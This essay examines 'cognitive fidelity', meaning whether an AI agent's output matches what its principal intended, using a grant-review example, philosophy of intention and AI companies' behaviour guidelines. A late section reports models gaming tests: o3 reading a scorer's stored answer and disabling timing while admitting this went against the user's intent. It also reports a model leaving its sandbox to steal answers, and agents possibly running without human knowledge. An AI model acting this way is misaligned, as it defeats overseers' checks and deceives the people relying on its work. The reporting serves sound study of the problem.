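# Cognitive fidelity: how faithfully an AI agent's output reflects what a person intended

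## What cognitive fidelity means

Cognitive fidelity is the degree to which an AI agent's output reflects the intent of the person it serves. It matters most for intellectual work such as research, analysis and writing, where an agent can produce competent work that is still not what the person meant. The phrase has no settled definition in this sense and is not an established metric; searches of preprints, news, Wikipedia and the wider web in late 2026 found no work that defines it this way. Researchers in training and education use the phrase to mean other things, and several related terms partly overlap with the meaning used here.

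An AI agent is, broadly, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that the field has no agreed definition. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. The person on whose behalf an agent acts is the principal.

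An instruction is the words the principal uses to give the agent a task. Her intent is what she wants done, including purposes and limits she doesn't state. Sometimes she or someone else also writes a specification, which describes what counts as doing the task properly. Even a long specification leaves things out. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), propose a framework for delegating work to AI agents and people that lists clear specifications and clarity of intent as separate parts of good delegation.

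### One instruction, two drafts

Suppose an economist is applying for a grant to study how a rise in the minimum wage affects working hours in small firms. She tells an agent, "Review the evidence on whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Two pages, for my grant application." The agent can open the rest of the application. Grant applications contain different kinds of review, so she may want an even-handed one that shows the funding panel she knows the field and is impartial, or one that stresses the open question her project would settle.

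A competent draft for the first reading might run like this:

Studies disagree about whether moderate increases in the minimum wage reduce employment. Some compare neighbouring areas on either side of a state border and find little or no loss of jobs. Others follow states over longer periods and find losses, mostly among teenagers and workers with little schooling. Much of the disagreement is about which places make a fair comparison. Taken together, the studies suggest that moderate increases have had small effects on total employment. There is less evidence on large increases.

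And for the second:

> Decades of research have not settled how a higher minimum wage affects the amount of work available, partly because many studies count jobs and fewer count hours. If an employer shortens every shift but dismisses nobody, the job count stays the same. Both the border comparisons that find little job loss and the longer studies that find losses among teenagers have this gap. This gap may matter most in small firms, where trimming a shift is easier than letting someone go.

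The two drafts draw on the same studies, and both would pass a fact-check. But they order the material differently, give space to different points and leave the reader with different conclusions. If the economist wanted the second draft but got the first, the panel will read that the question is mostly answered. If she wanted the first, the panel will read a pitch when she hoped to look impartial.

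An instruction like hers is underspecified, meaning that several materially different results would satisfy it. It also leaves open whether the agent writes "per cent" or "%", but that difference is not material because she does not care about it.

The agent could ask the economist what she meant, and agents do ask such questions. Anthropic sampled half a million completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, and had Claude classify why the agent had stopped. In 13% of cases it had stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 35% to offer the user a choice between approaches. One question would settle the economist's case, but the agent would first have to notice that her request has two readings. Each draft is a natural enough response to her words that an agent could write it without suspecting the other reading.

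### Why the match matters more when agents work alone

If a chatbot misreads the economist's request, she sees the wrong draft within seconds, says so and gets another. An agent that spends hours on the review searches for studies, discards most of them and decides which differences deserve a paragraph before it writes. If it misread her at the start, the misreading affected every one of those choices. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical account of delegation to AI, states, "What the principal meant and what the agent internalized may differ", and says that this difference carries over into later behaviour. The principal, here the economist, also cannot directly see the agent's internal state. She sees two finished pages, which don't include the studies the agent set aside.

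Long unsupervised runs are still the exception in the best usage data, which come from early 2026 and lean heavily towards software. The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and it mentions systems of several agents that already ran for hours. New users let the agent proceed without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still watching, but they stepped in when something looked wrong instead of checking each step. This works well for a crash or a failing test, but a review with the wrong emphasis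 doesn't look wrong until someone who knows its purpose reads it.

People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Across Anthropic's wider customer traffic, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

Agents have since become able to complete more work by themselves. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. A completion rate doesn't fully show whether agents did what people intended. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for aligning agents with the people who use them, holds that an agent can fail its user even when it finishes the task, for example by making decisions nobody authorised.

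The difficulty is greatest where no program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The models kept improving quickly on work such as coding but did worse where success was a matter of judgement. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models may have misread what METR wanted, or they may have understood it but lacked the skill to produce it. Only the first would be a failure of fidelity, and readers can't tell from the staff's verdict alone which happened.

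### Earlier uses of the phrase

The term "cognitive fidelity" is older than AI agents. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and other systems, use it to describe training simulations. Johnson and Buczkowski (2026), in *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems*, define it as "the degree to which simulations preserve the information-processing structure of operational tasks" and contrast it with physical fidelity, or how much a simulation looks and feels like the real thing. For example, a flight simulator can reproduce every switch in the cockpit, but if it presents problems one at a time, each with an obvious answer, the trainee doesn't practice the thinking that a real flight demands.

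To judge how much of that thinking a simulation preserved, Johnson and Buczkowski looked at four features of the task:

- whether the trainee has to combine information from several interdependent sources
- whether cues, decisions and actions depend on one another in time
- whether there is enough uncertainty that the trainee must watch for what comes next
- how much the trainee has to coordinate with automation or with other people

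An exercise can also demand realistic thinking without looking realistic. *Thoughts on Training Fidelity*, an essay by ShadowBox Training, which sells such exercises, gives the example of a tactical decision game. An infantry officer gets a sketch map, a short description of the situation and a strict deadline, and has to work out what is happening and decide what to do. The essay also distinguishes cognitive fidelity from two properties that are easily confused with it: functional fidelity, or whether a simulation behaves like the real system, and psychological fidelity, or whether it provokes the same feelings as the real situation.

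An experiment by Hochmitz and Yuviler-Gavish (2011), in *Physical fidelity versus cognitive fidelity training in procedural skills acquisition*, suggests that physical and cognitive fidelity improve different aspects of performance. They randomly assigned people learning a LEGO assembly task to real-world training, a virtual trainer that emphasised physical likeness, a virtual trainer that emphasised the task's cognitive aspects, or no training. All three trained groups were faster than the untrained group. The cognitive group was slower than the real-world group, but the physical group was not. Only the real-world and cognitive groups corrected errors significantly faster than the untrained group.

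Johnson and Buczkowski reached a stronger conclusion from 26 eye-tracking studies published between 2005 and 2025. In simulations with high cognitive fidelity, measures of where trainees looked had an average correlation of 0.48 with their performance, compared with 0.18 at medium fidelity and 0.07 at low. However, more than 80% of the studies were in the high category, so the medium and low averages come from at most five studies combined. They also observe that their field defines cognitive fidelity inconsistently and seldom measures it directly, so even the established sense of the term is fairly loose.

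The term also means something different for simulators. A simulation stands in for a task, and its cognitive fidelity depends on whether it makes the same demands on the trainee's mind. The economist hands over her review to avoid those demands, so the two pages have to match her intent, however they were produced. Her intent is also harder to establish. An analyst can watch pilots at work, list what they attend to and check a simulator against the list. Nobody can observe what the economist means in that way; they can only infer it from her words, her circumstances and what she says when asked. Surface quality is a poor guide in both cases. Fluent prose and tidy citations don't show that a review matches her intent, much as sharp graphics don't show that a simulator makes the right mental demands.

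Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) use the phrase in another sense in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, which studies language models that play schoolchildren so that teachers can practise on them. Each simulated child has a written profile of what it knows and what it gets wrong. Cognitive fidelity is how closely the model keeps to that profile, so a correct answer can be unfaithful. The model usually fails by being too capable. In a subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the lapses that human annotators marked involved knowledge or methods beyond the child's profile. The sample contained only conversations with at least one lapse, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model fails.

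Xu and colleagues also found that lapses recurred more often when the model had the earlier conversation as context. On the subtraction exercise, the lapse recurred in 61.7% of trials when they gave the original model only the question that had triggered it, and in 90.0% when they included the earlier conversation in the model's instructions. Testing with single questions would therefore have made the model look more faithful than it was in use.

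*AgentSWE* (2026) formally defines plain "fidelity" in a way that is closer to the agent sense. It studies coding agents that build other agents for a customer. The delivered agent receives a grade between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies the customer's requirement on each case. Its fidelity is the average grade over the kinds of case the customer cares about, estimated on cases the builder has not seen. An agent that breaks a non-negotiable condition, for instance by failing to launch, scores zero. This definition starts from a requirement that has already been stated, whereas the economist's problem is whether her statement conveyed what she meant.

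Other authors have coined related terms. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* uses "delegation fidelity" for users' sense of whether an AI kept to what they authorised, and Towards Data Science's *Prompt Fidelity* sets out to measure how much of a person's intent an agent carries out. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "cognitive alignment" to mean that an AI reasons similarly to its user, which is a requirement on the process more than the result. The older term "intent alignment" describes an AI that tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds.

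### What any measure has to settle

The trainers can be checked against a real task, and the simulated schoolchildren against a written profile. The economist's agent has no such reference, so before measuring its fidelity, we have to decide what to compare its output with.

An agent's output can be faithful to a person's literal instruction, to what she intended when she typed it, or to what she prefers once she sees the result. Both drafts follow the literal instruction, which was to review the evidence. If she had made up her mind when she typed it, only one of them matches her intent. But she might read the other draft, see that it suits the panel better, and prefer it. It would then be unclear whether the agent that wrote it had misunderstood her or understood her well.

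The economist could judge the review's fidelity herself, since she knows her purposes better than anyone, but a persuasive draft may change her memory of what she wanted. A second economist could judge whether the review is sound but would have to guess at her purpose. An AI judge would have to guess too, unless she wrote her purpose down first, and then the judge would have more information than she gave the agent.

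Fidelity has to be judged against a baseline, because no person or machine could recover everything she meant from seventeen words. If an agent's drafts match her intent six times in ten, it does poorly compared with a research assistant who manages nine from the same instruction, but well compared with one who manages four.

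## What the agent is supposed to be faithful to

An agent that writes the economist's review could be faithful to any of five things:

- her literal instruction
- what she meant by the instruction
- the purpose behind it
- what she would want if she were better informed
- her interests, meaning what is good for her whether or not she wants it

For small tasks, one result usually satisfies all five. If she asks for a list of studies sorted by year, the agent doesn't need to distinguish her words from her purpose, but it may have to for the grant review.

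Suppose by "review" she meant an even-handed survey, because that is what she has always put in her applications. Her purpose is to get the project funded. The funder's guidance, which she only skimmed, gives more marks for showing that a project is needed than for covering the field. Another team announced last month that it is collecting the same data on small firms. If she knew, she would switch to a different question, such as how firms set shift times. The panel will interview her about the review. She knows that writing it herself would prepare her better, but she hates writing reviews and would hand it over anyway.

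| If the agent is faithful to | it should produce |
|---|---|
| her literal instruction | either draft, or even two pages of studies with a sentence on each |
| what she meant | the even-handed draft |
| her purpose | the draft that stresses the gap in the research |
| what she would want if better informed | a review that leads up to the question about shift times |
| her interests | notes from which she can write the review herself |

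Her intent includes both what she meant by the instruction and her purposes in giving it, even those she leaves unstated. Her words are evidence of both. A considerate agent might tell her about the rival team or remind her of the interview, but she doesn't yet intend to change her question or to write the review herself. If the agent wrote a review about shift times without telling her, she would have two pages for a project she isn't proposing.

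Her meaning and her purpose conflict here. The agent could reasonably follow her purpose, since she wants a survey partly because she thinks it will help her get the money. But the choice of how to present herself to the panel was hers, and she may have reasons the agent can't see, such as a reputation for impartiality. The safer course is to write the even-handed draft and tell her how the funder awards marks, so that she can ask for the other draft if she prefers it.

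### Gabriel's six goals

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes a similar division for the wider question of what AI ought to be aligned with. The paper discusses six answers: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or well-being, and values. "Expressed intentions" roughly covers both the economist's meaning and her purpose.

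His objection to literal instructions is that people can't state everything they care about. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Researchers trained an AI to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, and it ran up a high score by circling endlessly without ever finishing the race.

Following intentions would avoid this, but Gabriel thinks the agent may then need to understand the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. To read "review" correctly, for instance, the economist's agent has to know what grant panels expect. Gabriel also doubts that alignment should stop at intentions, because they can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. And an agent that works faster than anyone can direct it will meet situations for which its principal has no clear intention.

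Most of these doubts are about whether an agent should do what its principal intends. That is separate from whether it did, since a draft can match a foolish intention exactly. Missing intentions are a different problem, because if the economist has no clear intention, it is hard to say what the draft should match.

Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. The economist's earlier applications all contain even-handed surveys. She may like such surveys, but she may also have reused old text or applied to funders who asked for them. Gabriel, drawing on the computer scientists Ng and Russell, points out that any observed behaviour could be the best choice under many different goals. Behaviour is also weak evidence of what a person wants in situations they have rarely faced. So her old applications are useful evidence of what she intends now, but the agent has no reason to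 be faithful to them for their own sake.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts Gabriel's list and points to an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, partly because they can be "adaptive". Gabriel takes this idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to want less. A researcher whose applications keep failing might likewise learn to ask only for something inoffensive.

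The imagined economist's informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Nobody can observe these directly, so the agent has to correct the preferences it sees, and someone has to decide how far to correct them. If she learns only about the rival team, she changes her question, but if she also learns how the next ten years of her career will turn out, she may leave economics.

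Gabriel finds more agreement about what makes a life go well than about which goals are rational, and an agent that served people's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves. But an act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He therefore concludes that an AI should follow values, doing what it morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines that. He sees an advantage in principles that combine a person's direction with objective limits. An AI may well be right to have such limits, but a review that respects all of them can still fail to reflect what the person intended.

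### Meaning more than the words

In "Meaning" (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed, roughly, that a speaker means something by her words if she intends them to produce a response in a hearer, and intends the hearer to respond because he recognises that intention. One of Grice's examples shows why the second condition matters. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead. She can see that for herself, whatever she makes of Herod's intentions, so he has shown her that John is dead without meaning it in Grice's sense, whereas he would have meant it if he had told her.

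On this account, the economist meant an even-handed survey if she intended the agent to recognise that she wanted one and to write it for that reason. She can mean this without using the word "even-handed", as long as she thinks the agent can work it out. If she also hoped that the review would flatter her old supervisor but gave no sign of it, that hope was not part of what she meant by the instruction.

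Grice's later paper "Logic and Conversation" (1975) explains how a hearer works out what a speaker leaves unsaid. Hearers assume that speakers are cooperating, which includes being relevant and giving as much information as needed. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner, the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it may be open, since the remark would otherwise be no help. In the same way, the agent can assume that the economist had a reason to add "for my grant application", and infer that a funding panel will read the review and that she wants it to help her application.

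In "Meaning", Grice also described how people resolve ambiguity. They look for the reading that fits a purpose the speaker obviously has, so they know that a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. This doesn't help much in choosing between the economist's drafts, because both are of some use to her. She wants the money and the panel's trust, and each draft serves one of those aims better than the other. Without such clues, Grice thought, we take speakers to mean what people normally mean by the words. Normal usage doesn't help much here either, because grant applications contain both kinds of review.

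### Mistakes in the list and mistakes in the shopping

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and changing the word corrects it. Anscombe added that it makes no difference whether the man wrote his own list or got it from his wife.

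The economist's intent is like the shopping list. If she wanted the even-handed survey and got the other draft, the draft has to change. But if a persuasive draft changes her memory of what she wanted, her account of her intent becomes like the detective's list, a record of what the agent produced. It will then match the draft however badly the agent misread her. Checking fidelity therefore requires some evidence of her intent from before she saw the draft.

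Anscombe allowed that what the man buys can differ from his list without any mistake in the shopping. He might change his mind in the shop, as people also do during long pieces of work, or the list might be unrealistic. If she went shopping in Oxford with tackle for catching sharks on her list, nobody would call it a mistake in her shopping if she came back without it. Similarly, if the economist asks for randomised experiments on a national minimum wage and none exist, an agent that returns without any has done nothing wrong.

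With delegation, the mistake can also be in the instructions. The man's wife may want margarine but write "butter" by mistake. If he buys butter, his shopping matches the list, but she doesn't get what she wanted. Similarly, an agent can follow its principal's instructions exactly and still not do what she intended, because she misstated them.

### Details nobody thought about

In a note in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who tells another person to show the children a game. The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker says he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

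The speaker's complaint is surely fair even if dice never crossed his mind. Otherwise, hardly anyone could complain about how others carried out their orders, because nobody who gives an order thinks through every way it could go wrong. He would have had to rule out poker, Russian roulette and every other unsuitable game.

Explaining why the complaint is fair is harder. The speaker presumably wanted the children to have some harmless fun, and gambling doesn't fit that purpose. Most adults also know, without being told, what people expect of someone looking after their children. A different explanation is that the speaker would have said no if someone had asked him at the time whether dice would do.

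Wittgenstein gives an explanation of this last kind elsewhere in the book. A teacher has told a pupil to keep adding two, and insists that he already meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, though he did not think of that step when he gave the order. Wittgenstein suggests the teacher is entitled to claim roughly that, if someone had asked him then which number should follow 1000, he would have answered 1002. Wittgenstein compares this to a man saying that if someone had fallen into the water, he would have jumped in after them.

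The economist's case is like the dice example. She never told the agent not to invent studies, and the possibility probably didn't occur to her. If the agent invents one, she can still truthfully say that this isn't what she meant.

### Whether fidelity can be undefined

The economist may not have thought about invented studies because her other intentions already rule them out. If she also hasn't thought about what the review should emphasize, it may be because she hasn't decided yet.

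Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that unfinished intentions are normal. People don't have the time or knowledge to plan everything at once, so they settle on an end and leave many of the means for later. Someone who decides to visit a friend in another city on Saturday has a real plan, even if she hasn't chosen between the train and the car. She can't also agree to have lunch at home that day, and she still has to choose a way of travelling. In Bratman's account, the details she adds later must be consistent with her other plans and must be enough to carry this one out.

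Gabriel mentions Bratman's view in a footnote and draws a consequence for AI: a fast-working system could face choices on which a person's explicit intentions give only incomplete guidance. For cognitive fidelity, this leads to an argument that the whole idea has gaps in it:

1. Fidelity compares an agent's output with its principal's intent.
2. Intentions for complex work are partial.
3. On many details, therefore, there is no fact about what the principal intended.
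4. On those details, fidelity is undefined.

The opening premise follows from the definition of fidelity, so one could avoid the conclusion by changing the definition. If fidelity meant serving the economist's interests, there might be a best choice of emphasis that she had never considered. But then the agent could score high without doing what she meant.

Her intention is also clearly incomplete. Writing two pages involves hundreds of choices about which studies to include and how much to say about each, and she made very few of them before handing over the task.

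It is less clear that partial intentions leave no fact about what a person intended in cases she never considered. Wittgenstein's dice example shows that a person can mean to exclude something without having thought about it. Bratman's account supports the same conclusion. The economist intends to submit an application that she can defend to a panel, and invented studies would defeat that plan. That is a fact about what she intends, even though she never considered the case.

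Someone who rejects the argument can go further and say that how she would have answered if asked determines what she intended on every other point. She may never have thought about whether to give a paragraph to teenagers' jobs, but if the agent had asked, she would have answered, and her answer would have shown what she intended. On this view, there is almost always a fact for the agent to match, namely how she would have responded.

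But her response can depend on the question. If the agent asks, "Do you want the panel to see that you're impartial?", she says yes, and it writes the even-handed draft. If it instead asks, "Do you want the panel to see why your project is needed?", she says yes just as sincerely, and it writes the other one. Psychologists have found such effects even when the options stay the same. In "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the results in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the programme with a certain outcome over a gamble. When they described the same results to another group in terms of deaths, 22% did. Choosing between drafts differs greatly from choosing between gambles, but the study shows how much wording can matter.

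What the economist wants can also change over time. On Monday she might ask for the even-handed draft, and on Tuesday, after lunch with a colleague who has just won a grant, she might ask for the other one. We can't tell from the instruction she typed on Monday morning which preference the agent should be faithful to.

One could try to standardize the conditions by asking her at the moment she gives the instruction, in neutral words and without telling her anything new. This removes the influence of Tuesday's lunch, but it doesn't always produce an answer. She may say, "I hadn't thought about that. Let me see." If she then thinks it over and chooses, she is filling in her plan, as Bratman described. Her choice is a new decision, and it would be odd to say the agent should have been faithful to it before she made it.

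The objection still works for a great many details. She would say no to invented studies however and whenever the agent asked. She would also say no to a six-page review, or one about the maximum wage. A sensible rule would be that she intends a detail if she would give the same answer to every reasonable way of asking about it, at around the time she gave the instruction. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly. They count "he is tall" as true only if he is tall by every reasonable cutoff.

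With that rule, the argument's conclusion holds for fewer details than it first seemed to. Fidelity is undefined only where her answers would shift, so an agent that invents a study has been unfaithful no matter what else she left open. Some of the details she left open don't matter to her, like the choice between "per cent" and "%", but the emphasis of the review does, because it could decide whether she gets the grant. If she really hadn't made up her mind about the emphasis, neither draft is unfaithful on that point, but one may still be a much worse choice.

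To measure how much of a typical task is undefined in this way, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same details more than once, in different words. An agent can reduce the undefined part as it works, since a good question may lead its principal to decide. But each question takes some of the time she hoped to save, so it makes sense for the agent to ask about emphasis and choose the percentage sign itself.

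### How OpenAI and Anthropic tell models to read requests

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both have had to decide how far a model should go beyond a person's words. OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. The first of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that this means understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word.

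*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of two mistakes a model can make when interpreting a user's instructions. If it follows them only literally, it is least useful in cases the user didn't foresee. If it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", it replaces her judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how she might respond to relevant information or a chance to reconsider, and to raise such points when appropriate. For example, it can help someone reflect before she sends an angry email she might regret. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

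This rule separates what the economist intends from what she would want if she were better informed. A model that finds out about the rival team should tell her. It should not write the review as though she had switched to shift times, even if it is sure that she would.

The current text of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) dates from 21 January. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, list five things for Claude to attend to when someone gives it a task:

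- Immediate desires are the results the person is asking for, which Claude should read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content.
- Final goals are the deeper aims behind the request. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out, because the person probably wants the whole program to work, but it need not fix them.
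- Background desiderata are unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language the person is already using.
- Autonomy is the person's right to make decisions within her own purview. Claude can object to the way she wants a bug fixed, but it should then try to fix it her way.
- Wellbeing is her long-term flourishing, which Claude should consider without being paternalistic.

Immediate desires and final goals closely match what the economist meant and the purpose behind it. Wellbeing adds her interests, and autonomy limits what Claude may do to serve them. So Claude could suggest that she write the review herself to prepare for the interview, but if she still wanted a draft, Claude should write it.

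Background desiderata are another problem for the idea that what a person would have said determines what she intended. Askell and Carlsmith note that a user might not mention these standards even if asked to spell out her final goals. The economist might honestly try to list everything she wants from the review and forget to say that it should be in British English, but that wouldn't show she had no view about it.

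The companies give somewhat different advice on ambiguous requests. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's model should cover all the possibilities if it can and ask for clarification as needed. For the economist, that might mean writing both drafts, or an even-handed survey that ends with a paragraph on the gap. In two pages, such a survey could easily be too dull to sell the project and too pointed to look impartial. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". They also count asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault. Claude would then write one draft or ask one question, depending on whether it noticed that her request had two readings.

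Both companies want models to use context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to infer what someone intends. Mowshowitz adds that this background should not override the details of the request. If the economist asked for a one-sided review this time, her earlier even-handed reviews would not justify ignoring that request.

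Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character. Askell and Carlsmith say they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. As a result, when it comes to interpreting requests, OpenAI fairly sharply prohibits its models from acting on decisions they only predict, while Anthropic asks Claude not to assume more than is reasonable about what a user "really" wants. OpenAI's version is easier to check, since one can ask whether the economist had decided something or the model only predicted that she would. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals.

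An agent often can't wait for the principal to decide everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, OpenAI expects a model doing agentic work to fill in missing details by itself while controlling its effects on the world. Combined with the rule about predicted decisions, this suggests that if the economist has not chosen an emphasis and isn't there to ask, the agent should pick one, because it can't write two pages without any, and tell her that it made the choice.

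## How fidelity differs from competence, motive and good conduct

An agent can try hard to do what the economist wants and still give her the wrong review. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it "is trying to do" what that person wants it to do. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment.

Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for his employer because he thinks she likes them, when she actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because he was trying to do what she wanted and was only wrong about what that was. Knowing her tastes better would make him a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Cognitive fidelity, by contrast, depends on whether the result matches her intent, whatever his motive. Here it doesn't, because she wanted oranges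 and got apples.

Motive and output can come apart in several ways. Suppose again that the economist meant an even-handed survey.

One agent tries to help her but misreads what she wants. Because so much of her application is about the gap in the research, it writes the draft that stresses the gap. The agent is intent aligned because it is trying to help, and competent because its prose is clear and its citations are correct, but it has not written the review she intended.

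Another agent is just as willing and understands what she wants, but it is weak at economics. It covers both sides fairly but misreports two of the estimates and explains the disagreement badly. The result is the kind of review she meant, but poorly done. Lack of skill makes the review worse without making it unfaithful, unless the errors are so bad that it becomes one-sided.

An indifferent agent might do better than either. It might produce a balanced survey whenever a request contains the word "review", no matter who asks or why. The economist would get exactly what she meant, but only by luck, because she would have got the same two pages if she had meant the other draft. Her draft would be faithful even though the agent is unreliable. The only way to discover that unreliability is to give the agent requests with different intentions behind them and see whether its output changes too.

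Finally, an agent might work out that the economist wants an even-handed survey and write the pitch anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded writing that sounds exciting. She can't tell this draft from the one by the agent that misread her. A sentence of explanation would have corrected that agent, but it might not change what this one writes.

Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise, partly because it isn't clear what counts as a motive in an AI system. He rejects the simple answer that its motive is whatever its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to say that they are all trying to reproduce. He finds "what H wants", where H is the person, even more problematic than "trying". A measure of fidelity also has the problem of defining what the person wants, but it can compare the two pages without considering the agent's motives.

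### Cheating that a model could recognise

There is good evidence of something like the agent that understands what a person intended and does otherwise. It comes from reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. The boat-racing AI that circled for points was an early case, and ignorance could explain it, since that system had no information about what people expect of a race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes newer models whose reward hacking often can't be explained by ignorance.

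In one task, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast version of a small program that runs on graphics chips. The scoring code calculated the correct answer, compared o3's answer with it and timed the program. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned that instead of doing the calculation itself. It also switched off the step that let the scorer measure the running time, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

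METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. It put the question ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different. The true rates may be higher on both sets, since METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed some that the other caught.

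METR also tried telling o3 more plainly what was wanted. It added different instructions to the prompt for one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

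The people who did METR's tasks for comparison earned more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

This may not be understanding. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks did match the user's intentions, so misreading may explain part of the behaviour. METR also allows that a model may treat such tasks as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. In addition, o3 gave its ten answers after it had produced the plan, so it may not have considered the user's intentions until it was asked.

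METR could partly check this last point. It wrote a classifier, which OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the model's reasoning from the 15 runs that looked most suspicious and from 10 others. METR confirmed that o3 had discussed the hacks in the flagged reasoning, in much the same terms as in its visible output. So o3 had not used the hacks by accident, but it is harder to say whether it had weighed them against the user's wishes at the time.

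Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of failure has occurred. METR left one task out of its count because the task permits only a few mathematical operations and models often used forbidden ones. The models might have been cheating or lost track of the rule.

Other testers got similar results. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compares five models in four scenarios, two adapted from published tests of cheating and one from METR's own work. o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the earlier Claude 3.7. So the tendency to cheat varies a good deal between models that can all follow plain English instructions.

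The problem continued into 2026. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an OpenAI hacking test from July in which an unreleased model left its isolated environment, reached the open internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. This is weaker evidence than o3's ten answers, because hacking was the assignment and the model could more easily have misunderstood its limits. But in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

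Not every failure of fidelity is a misunderstanding, so clearer instructions, more background and better questions from the agent won't always fix the problem. METR's added instructions were about as clear as instructions get, and they barely helped. A test of fidelity therefore has to examine what an agent does. If the test had only asked o3 to describe what its user wanted, o3 would have earned full marks on the graphics program.

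The economist's agent has no scoring program to tamper with, but she reads its draft and decides whether she likes it. METR expects something like reward hacking wherever training rewards a model for pleasing a judge, because convincing the judge can be easier than doing what the judge asked. The agent could therefore write a review that convinces the economist without being what she wanted.

Training a model not to cheat is difficult because penalising it whenever a monitor detects cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect. METR prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then close them, although this takes more work.

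### Authority and loyalty

Long before AI, the law had to decide what someone may do on another person's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the American law of agency with the way computer scientists think about agents. In law, the relationship begins when a principal agrees that someone will act for her and under her control, and that person agrees.

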